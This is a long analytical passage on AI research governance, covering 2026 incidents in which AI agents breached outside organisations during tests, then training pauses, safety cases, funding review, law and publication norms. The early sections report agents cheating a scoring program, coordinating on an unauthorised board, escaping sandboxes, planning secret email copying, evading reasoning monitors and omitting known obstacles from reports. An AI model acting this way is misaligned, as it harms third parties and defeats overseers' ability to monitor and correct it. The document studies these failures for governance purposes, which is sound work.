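OpenAI let three outsiders, Greenblatt and two colleagues, investigate. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026), the investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on that week. Although the visit was short, their findings give some independent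 support to OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to pass a test.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, but the leaders of that effort did not understand that agents had been using the service to communicate, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

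OpenAI also ran these tests without the safety instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that protected its public products. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The 100-fold difference is more informative, because those protections already existed when the tests were run.

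The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applied only to models intended for public release would not have covered that model.

### Breaches during other companies' tests

Other developers then checked their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. It said it had configured the tests wrongly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several similar disclosures. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in the set-up of a test by Irregular, a security firm. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May.

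If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, about one run in 47,000 led to a breach. A developer that checked a few hundred runs by hand would almost certainly find no breaches.

These counts do not show which company is most careful, because they also depend on how hard each one looked and how willing it was to disclose what it found. Google disclosed its breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the non-profit that took part in the OpenAI investigation, had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what in a model's training led to the worst of them. Without these steps, a company may close the particular gap its agents used without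 changing their tendency to look for gaps.

### Pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI's reasons were the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a post in which OpenAI explained that more capable models are riskier to build and test, even inside the company. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when it published its account of the breach. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning.

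OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The public learned of this pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

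This time OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could exploit trivially while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out escapes that are more difficult or that the monitors would detect.

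Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review describing further weaknesses they had found, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

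### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

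OpenAI never saw enough trouble with GPT-2 to stop its release. Refusing to release a model protects only the people outside the laboratory who would have used it or been harmed by its use. A model that exceeds its instructions can do so just as easily when the instructions come from the company's own staff.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was how it reported its work to users. The new model had some trouble with this too. OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released, so they don't show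 how much the new model improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. That ability matters most inside a laboratory. Before OpenAI's staff used it more widely, the company tested the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of research systems and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

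### The position in December 2026

In early December OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, without internet access, but Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on 30 November. He said that no incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that pretraining was postponed from November to January, and will be delayed further if Anthropic is not satisfied by then. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend.

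Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei wrote, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before. Anthropic's share price still rose by 15.9 per cent on the day, so investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

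On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

### Thresholds that trigger duties inside the laboratory

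Developers can pause work after something goes wrong, but they can also decide in advance that a model with certain abilities needs protection during development. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, set one threshold for deploying a model and a higher one for continuing to train it, a separation that thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The framework's 2025 version requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level.

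OpenAI applied such a threshold to its model Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to everything the model did with software tools. It did not formally give Astra that rating until 1 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff must stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

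But someone has to test a model to discover that it has crossed a threshold, and in July the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI's newer rule partly avoids this problem by requiring staff to monitor all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever those tests later show. A developer can apply such a rule from the first day by assuming that a new model will be at least as capable as the last one.

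To control internal use, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. That may be long enough to see warning signs. At OpenAI, the agents first used the internet without authorisation 14 days after their first unauthorised message on 12 May. But this will achieve little unless somebody is watching the model during that time and has the authority to extend the wait.

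### A safety case for a model that does not exist yet

Some proposals would require a developer to justify a training run before starting it. They use the *safety case*, which comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, in which it includes designing, training and fine-tuning a system.

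In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further large training runs. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

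OpenAI wants to locate the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight scores 8, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity suits a rule that has to apply early because developers can use the scaling laws of 2020 to predict it fairly well before a training run begins.

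The link between a given score and safety is much less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, reports both points, citing TechCrunch. A model may also gain a dangerous ability while its perplexity falls only slightly.

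A safety case for a training run also lacks the best evidence, because the developer can't yet test the trained model as an engineer can test a railway signal. Before the run, it can't show that the model will behave well, but it can show that the computers are isolated, that monitors catch misbehaviour staged by testers, and that specific people can stop the run. It can also train smaller models first, as OpenAI did in August before its largest run. This has the same weakness as staged release, since a small model's good behaviour is weakest as evidence about abilities that only the large one will have.

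The evidence may also get worse as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A case that was convincing for one model should therefore not be reused for the next without new tests. But even an imperfect case would have been useful in July, because anyone writing down why the ExploitGym tests were safe would have had to explain why the tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere.

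### Review when experiments are funded

The US government responded to the dispute over the H5N1 papers by attaching a risk review to its grants. Under a policy it issued in May 2024, researchers had to check their proposals against two categories, and their institution had to confirm the result. The first covered work with certain dangerous agents if the work might, for example, make a vaccine ineffective. The second covered work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and a federal department had to review this work before the government paid for it.

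The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and paused that funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. It defined such research broadly, as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" outcomes such as making an agent more transmissible. The order could therefore apply to a project because of a result the researchers had not sought.

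The National Institutes of Health asked grant holders to identify affected work and suspended dozens of projects. The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy. In the meantime, researchers had to plan multi-year experiments under rules the government had already promised to change.

Early review is hard even under stable rules. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even many vaccinated animals. A panel reading their proposal might well have approved it as pest control. The 2024 policy allowed for such surprises by requiring researchers to keep watching for them after work began. This seems essential to any review at the funding stage, because a proposal contains less information about a project than any later document.

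The government controls research through its funding, so it has little power over research it doesn't pay for. The 2025 order asked officials for a separate strategy for such research. Companies fund most of the largest AI models themselves. The nearest equivalent to a grant in AI is the decision to commit computing power to a training run, and under the proposals for safety cases, the review would happen at that point.

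### Midstream modulation

Between receiving a grant and publishing a paper, researchers make hundreds of small decisions about materials, methods and what to try next. In 2006 Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham argued that these decisions are a good opportunity to consider society's interests, an approach they called *midstream modulation*. In their model, funding decisions are upstream, laboratory work is midstream, and use and regulation are downstream.

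They observe that social considerations already affect laboratory work without anyone noticing, for instance when a safety rule or a sponsor's interests rule out a material. The next step is to make researchers aware of this, so that they can change course deliberately without anyone outside having to approve or forbid anything.

Fisher tried this by spending long periods in Mahajan's engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked researchers four questions about their work: what decision they faced, what considerations bore on it, what alternatives they had, and what might result. These conversations led to some practical changes, including a different catalyst for making carbon nanotubes. A later project placed social scientists and humanities scholars in about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia, usually for 12 weeks. Some of the scientists changed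 how they handled materials or designed experiments, and some began to discuss the wider purpose of their work. Several of the changes also helped the research, which answers the objection that ethical reflection only slows scientists down.

The evidence is limited because the laboratories had agreed to take part and the people who reported the changes had often helped make them. The studies were not designed to measure whether the changes made anyone outside the laboratories safer. Choosing a new catalyst is also easier than abandoning a promising project, especially when a competitor may publish first.

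Reflection also has to be able to lead to action. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May was midstream in this sense, but its observation did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can halt a run.

### Where the law draws the line

Laws also use quite different tests to decide where research ends. The American rule for universities dates from a presidential directive of September 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189. It provides that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government is to classify it. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific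 community", and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. The protection therefore depends on openness, and a company that keeps its results secret cannot easily claim it.

The EU AI Act instead bases its rules on whether a product has reached the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on other systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, so an agent's accidental escape from a closed test probably doesn't count.

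The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. Under Article 55, it must assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore debatable how far the duties cover a model that a company never intends to sell, like the one behind the July breach. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

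California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, directly addresses internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party", which excludes internal use. Large developers must nevertheless publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

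The law's reporting rule is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the conditions for deception, and lawyers could argue either way.

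OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its risk processes apply to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models when the danger is that they will circumvent oversight, as one did two months later. OpenAI took the wording on internal models almost directly from the Californian law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and testing. Lawmakers later rewrote the Act to follow California's law more closely. Even the earlier, stricter version would probably not have covered the July breach, because the agents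 were taking a test.

### What earlier control costs

Controls that begin before release affect much more work than controls at the point of release, since most experiments never lead to a product. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also reported significant costs and delays to its research. It had to suspend some work, including safety research, which it moved to secure systems first.

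Early review is especially likely to obstruct harmless research when dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose a funder reviews 1,000 proposals, five of them dangerous, and its reviewers identify four of the five but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the roughly 54 proposals flagged, about 50 will be harmless. Asking a month of further questions about each flagged proposal may be justified to catch the four dangerous ones, but refusing to fund any of them would stop about 50 harmless projects on weak evidence.

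Reviewers can reduce this burden by regulating the conditions of the work more often than its subject. Biologists already do this when they match a laboratory's level of containment to the organism inside it, which doesn't require predicting what the experiment will find. OpenAI's rule that all sufficiently capable models need monitoring during training works the same way, as would a requirement to keep weights secure. Small groups would mostly avoid the burden if the requirements depended on the size of the model, as they do in California.

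But containment can fail, as it did in Birmingham in 1978 and at OpenAI in 2026. When the worst outcome of an experiment is a pandemic, or a model that its developers could not stop, even a small chance of failure may be too much. In those few cases, somebody has to decide whether the work should happen at all, before there are any results to judge.

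## Who decides and who answers for the result

Whoever stops an experiment or withholds a model has to answer for that choice, and AI researchers have never agreed that this should be their job. In the dispute over GPT-2, Shevlane found four views of what scientists owe society. Critics of OpenAI's policy often mixed these views, even though the views lead to different conclusions.

### Four views of science and society

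Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory what they would do with a model that seemed likely to do more harm than good. The researcher could not imagine such a model and said that knowledge is ultimately good for the world. Even pioneers of nuclear physics such as Einstein and Feynman, the researcher said, thought their work had been beneficial. This was a poor example, since Einstein called his letter recommending nuclear weapons the "one great mistake" of his life.

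The argument has two premises, that knowledge benefits society and that a trained model is knowledge. The second is doubtful because a model consists of numbers that even its makers can barely interpret. Only about ten of the 1,449 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2019 dealt with interpreting such systems, and people can use a model for years while learning little from it. The first premise may hold on average, but each piece of research may still need assessing, just as people want each medicine tested even if they believe that medicines do more good than harm.

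The second view is that society determines what a technology does. A professor who also worked for a technology company pointed out that someone can stab a person in the eye with a pen. Shevlane asked whether a bomb was better suited to harm, and the professor said no, because even a pen's effects depend on things like literacy. A pen's effects do depend on such things, but bombs would probably kill more people than pens in the same society.

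A more careful version of the argument is about who can act. Governments can punish misuse, while researchers can't and have little training in economics or regulation. One doctoral student concluded that researchers should identify the risks and explain them to everyone else. That is sensible if a warning leaves the government time to act, but it helps little if strangers can misuse a model on the day of its release.

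Another student expected their own research to be "pretty harmful" but carried on because somebody else would do it anyway. Being replaceable reduces the difference one person makes, but rarely to zero. If a replacement would need four months, the first researcher still decides what happens during that time. OpenAI gained at least about four months by withholding GPT-2.

Some researchers were more worried about the public's reaction. One thought OpenAI had been right to withhold the model but had explained its reasons to "the wrong audience", meaning journalists. Another compared overstating AI's abilities to running up a credit card debt of public trust that the whole industry would have to repay. They feared a backlash that would reduce funding. This is a good argument for accuracy, but a field also loses public trust if it plays down a real danger. The concern is also hard to reconcile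 with the second view, because governments cannot manage risks that researchers discuss only among themselves.

The fourth view is that society should share in the decision, since nobody chose scientists to weigh benefits and harms for everyone else. Salesforce claimed to have done something like this before releasing its text generator CTRL in 2019. The paper that introduced the model, *CTRL* (2019), describes a review by experts at the Partnership on AI, who drew on "a broad set of values from across society".

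The partner organisations, many of them non-profits, took no part in this review. The Partnership had no procedure for consulting them, so a few of its own staff handled the request, under non-disclosure agreements. They gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might look back a year later and regret publishing. Salesforce's researchers worked out the answers with the company's ethics team and sent back only a summary of their conclusions. One Partnership staff member worried that the draft paper did not make clear who had been involved, and the Partnership asked Salesforce to correct this.

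The questions may still have improved the decision. But Salesforce thought about society without consulting it. Real participation would require letting people outside the company see the evidence and agreeing on what happens if they object. That would be impractical for thousands of papers a year, though perhaps not for a few of the most powerful models.

### Should laboratories be the centre of control?

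In *Pretrained AI Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), who also worked on CTRL, make a fuller case for looking beyond the laboratory. They begin with what motivates developers, which is competition for the best score on shared tests. Psychologists have found that specific, difficult goals improve people's performance but can also narrow their attention. Varshney and colleagues therefore doubt that developers competing in this way will restrain themselves.

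Varshney and colleagues want makers and users to share responsibility, since makers neither plan nor control uses like the following. Rural Americans used Ford's Model T to power washing machines and butter churns, and Ford eventually sold kits for modifying the car. Within about a year of Google's release of the language model BERT, other people had adapted it for medicine and patent law. Somebody also used an earlier image model to build DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women. Varshney and colleagues also want somebody to monitor models after release, as drug regulators monitor drugs.

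Salesforce's researchers are right that a rule covering only the first release will miss much of what follows. But their doubts about scientists' self-restraint are at least as good a reason for outside regulation as for publication. Shevlane finds their reasoning arguably circular, because they described scientists as unable to hold back and then used this to justify not holding back.

The comparison with drugs also weakens their case, because a regulator can withdraw a drug but Salesforce could not withdraw CTRL after releasing it. The company mainly asked users to email it about what they were doing. Monitoring is much more useful to someone who can still act on the results. This supports the reply from OpenAI's policy staff that the high cost of training gives a laboratory its one chance to influence how a model is used, and that the laboratory loses this chance when it publishes the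 weights.

Responsibility can be shared unequally. The person who built DeepNude deserves most of the blame for it. A laboratory should answer for the misuse it could have foreseen, and for whether it kept any way to respond.

### The duty to foresee harm

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas gave a more general account of this duty in a 2003 article on scientists' moral responsibilities. Everyone has a duty not to be reckless (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) or negligent (overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Douglas argues that scientists have this duty too, because knowledge is not valuable enough for its pursuit to outweigh everything else. They could hand the duty to someone else only if that person followed their work closely and could overrule them. Scientists who value their independence therefore have a reason to consider the consequences themselves.

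Many researchers who call misuse society's problem also object to outsiders restricting what they publish. On Douglas's account, they can't easily be free from both responsibility for misuse and outside restrictions.

Her standard does not require scientists to predict everything. OpenAI's staff were hardly negligent for not foreseeing that people would use CLIP to steer image generators. A laboratory whose own tests show that a model can break into computers has much less excuse. The standard is harder to apply when danger builds up over hundreds of papers, because each author may add only a small and reasonable risk. Someone who sees more of the field, such as a funder or a government, has to take responsibility for the total risk.

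### The Partnership on AI's division of duties

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) cites Douglas to support its claim that researchers can't separate their work's effects from their moral obligations. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

Researchers should state in their papers what they contributed and why, what might follow from it, and how much computing they used. The computing figure helps readers estimate what an attacker would have to spend to build something similar. Researchers should also make it normal to discuss consequences during the work. Research leaders should review projects early and commend people who identify possible harm.

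Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers whether authors have properly considered the consequences, much as they already ask whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel from several disciplines should then decide whether a risky paper needs redaction, delay or some other restriction. Keeping the two decisions separate makes it less risky for authors to be candid. Partnership on AI also advises the panel not to rely only on the risks authors list.

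The amount of reflection should be proportional to a paper's contribution. A paper reporting a minor improvement can cite someone else's discussion, while one reporting a breakthrough should include its own. This avoids much repetitive writing, but it gives researchers a reason to understate their contribution. A small improvement can also make a harmful use practical, and the document leaves that problem to the separate panel.

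The field later did some of what the recommendations called for, though it is hard to know how much they contributed. NeurIPS kept its checklist, but it had announced it some weeks before the recommendations appeared, and it already used ethics reviewers. Review before a project begins remains less common. Authors still found it difficult to be candid. The ICLR 2022 paper had included a frank warning, which its authors removed during review. Outsiders can rarely tell whether managers commend people who raise concerns.

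### How the roles have changed

The recommendations mostly leave out universities, funders and governments, whose roles have also changed:

| | Under the upstream–downstream model | When sharing depends on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Shows that a result is true | Also foresees likely uses and identifies hazardous details |
| Laboratory | Publishes its work or keeps trade secrets | Also vets users, monitors them and withdraws access |
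| Conference or journal | Judges scientific merit | Also checks whether authors have considered harm, and occasionally restricts a paper |
| University | Gets the same papers and code as everyone else | May have to apply to a company for access |
| Funder | Chooses promising projects | Also screens projects before there are results |
| State | Regulates products and punishes misuse | Also sets duties for research and may help decide who gets access |

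Laboratories have gained the most power. A laboratory that sells access to a dangerous model writes the rules, investigates suspected violations and imposes the penalties. Democratic governments usually give these tasks to separate bodies and provide a right of appeal. A rejected applicant can normally only ask the same laboratory again.

Some controls have limited university research more than others. Most academics had to wait for the larger versions of GPT-2, but once OpenAI opened the GPT-3 interface, researchers could test that model without working closely with the company's staff. Shevlane reports that academics studied GPT-3's behaviour very thoroughly, so restricting weights does not have to exclude universities. However, academics had no copy of the model, so they could not examine its internal workings.

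Only a government can impose duties on an AI company that needs neither a grant nor a publisher.

### Who checks the laboratory?

A laboratory may profit from what it withholds for safety reasons, so Partnership on AI suggests that authors disclose their funding in more detail and report any changes their company made to a paper. These disclosures would have helped readers of Google's papers in 2020, when the company was asking some authors not to portray its technology negatively.

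Outside reviewers can check a laboratory's judgement if they have enough access and the freedom to publish what they find. The Partnership's staff had neither when they advised Salesforce. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had both, but for only six days. The later review by METR and Redwood Research did not verify OpenAI's repairs.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months would have time to follow up on such repairs and might see a model before anyone decides to release it. But both commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it.

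Payment can also compromise evaluators, or at least make them look compromised. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics test. The funding became public only after the company achieved a record score on the test.

Financial auditors have a similar difficulty, since they work inside the companies that pay them. The law reduces it by specifying what auditors must report and to whom. Embedded evaluators would need comparable protection, including a right to publish and a public body that could receive urgent warnings from them. Without these, a company could use their presence as reassurance while keeping their criticism private.

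### Results without the tool: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Mathematicians could read the papers but not use the model. Other companies have reported similar work, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions another unreleased research version.

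Mathematics is probably the subject best suited to this arrangement. A proof contains its own evidence, so a reader who can follow it does not need to know what produced it. OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Someone must still check that the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper, and neither check can establish that a result is new or important.

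The remaining results need human readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of AI proofs, acknowledges that correctness in such specialised work is hard to establish without expert review. The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean version. If two specialists spent a month on each, the work would take 36 person-years. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major results, but mathematicians would have to do most of the checking.

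A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Techno-Science reports. The company keeps the earlier versions public. This quick, public correction is close to Merton's organised scepticism, and OpenAI deserves some credit for making it possible.

Colleagues can check much less of what OpenAI reports about the model. When the company announced ten results in the summer, Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The October release did give the number of problems, but dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, about 9 per cent, does not give a success rate, because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

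Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but two of the most prominent did not, and a person had edited one of those two for readability. OpenAI did not publish the prompts it gave the model, so outsiders can't find out how much help the model had or whether it would succeed again.

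Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, and not to turn results into marketing. OpenAI consulted the group and published estimates of the computing, but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name. The group had no power to make OpenAI comply. Business Standard also reports that OpenAI formed the group, which other accounts describe simply as independent.

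Some mathematicians also worry about authorship and priority, according to Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). A company with a private model can publish first on a problem that someone without access to the model has worked on for years. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes how Meta reported, around the same time, that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through the ordinary chat window. Other people with access can at least try to repeat that work.

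Mathematicians can set some conditions themselves. In the Leiden Declaration, quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), a group of them assert that they can choose whether and how to adopt AI and that they have a responsibility to keep their discipline flourishing. A journal could accept a correct proof from a secret model but refuse to print claims about the model's abilities unless the company supplied the prompts and a record of failed attempts.

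In other sciences, results would be harder to separate from the tool. If a secret model proposed a new drug, other researchers could not confirm that the drug worked by reading the paper. They would have to run experiments, possibly for years. When the finding is about the model itself, as in much AI research, keeping the model secret also keeps most of the evidence from other researchers.

### Products instead of papers

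Shevlane ended his 2022 thesis by asking whether science is the right setting for building AI as capable as people. He argued that if researchers develop it one paper at a time, the first laboratory to succeed will be only one paper ahead of every rival with enough computing power. That laboratory could plan a careful release and still have little influence over what its rivals do.

He tentatively suggested organising the field around products, as in chip design and pharmaceuticals. Companies would keep new methods as trade secrets and sell access to models, and even to training methods that customers could use without seeing how they worked. Governments would set safety standards and limit which abilities companies could offer. Academics would concentrate on understanding AI systems, with access deep enough to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

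Shevlane conceded that companies might not build AI safely and that governments might regulate it badly. He also disclosed that he had joined DeepMind, which has commercial interests in the subject, after finishing the draft. The academic part of his plan extended an existing trend. Several interviewees said that companies trained large models and universities analysed them, an arrangement one doctoral student called "kind of backwards".

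By 2026, AI companies had adopted much of the commercial part of the plan. DeepMind was delaying or withholding strategic papers, and the leading developers were selling access to models whose weights they kept private. The academic part was further behind. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an offer to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. The offer is generous, but it doesn't let them examine how training produced the models.

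The regulation was incomplete too. Drug companies keep some of their methods secret, but they have to show a regulator their trial results before selling a drug. European and Californian laws require large AI developers to assess certain risks, but not to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

Secrecy may also gain less time than the plan needs. If competitors catch up as quickly as Anthropic expected them to match Claude Mythos Preview, the lead will be a weak basis for controlling a technology that stays dangerous for decades.

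Rules about products would also miss models that companies never intend to sell, like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Moving research into companies can therefore make its most dangerous stage harder for outsiders to see, unless regulators and evaluators have access to it.

Deep access would be valuable even without the rest of Shevlane's plan. Academics could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or look for the stage of training at which a dangerous tendency appears. But Shevlane recognised that the same access might reveal how to build the model. To reduce that risk, vetted academics could run approved experiments on the company's computers, and somebody outside the company could decide which experiments to approve.

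If companies stop publishing and neither academics nor regulators gain access in return, society loses the scrutiny that papers made possible and gains little control over the models. A government could allow a developer to withhold its methods on safety grounds only if the developer opened the model to independent study.
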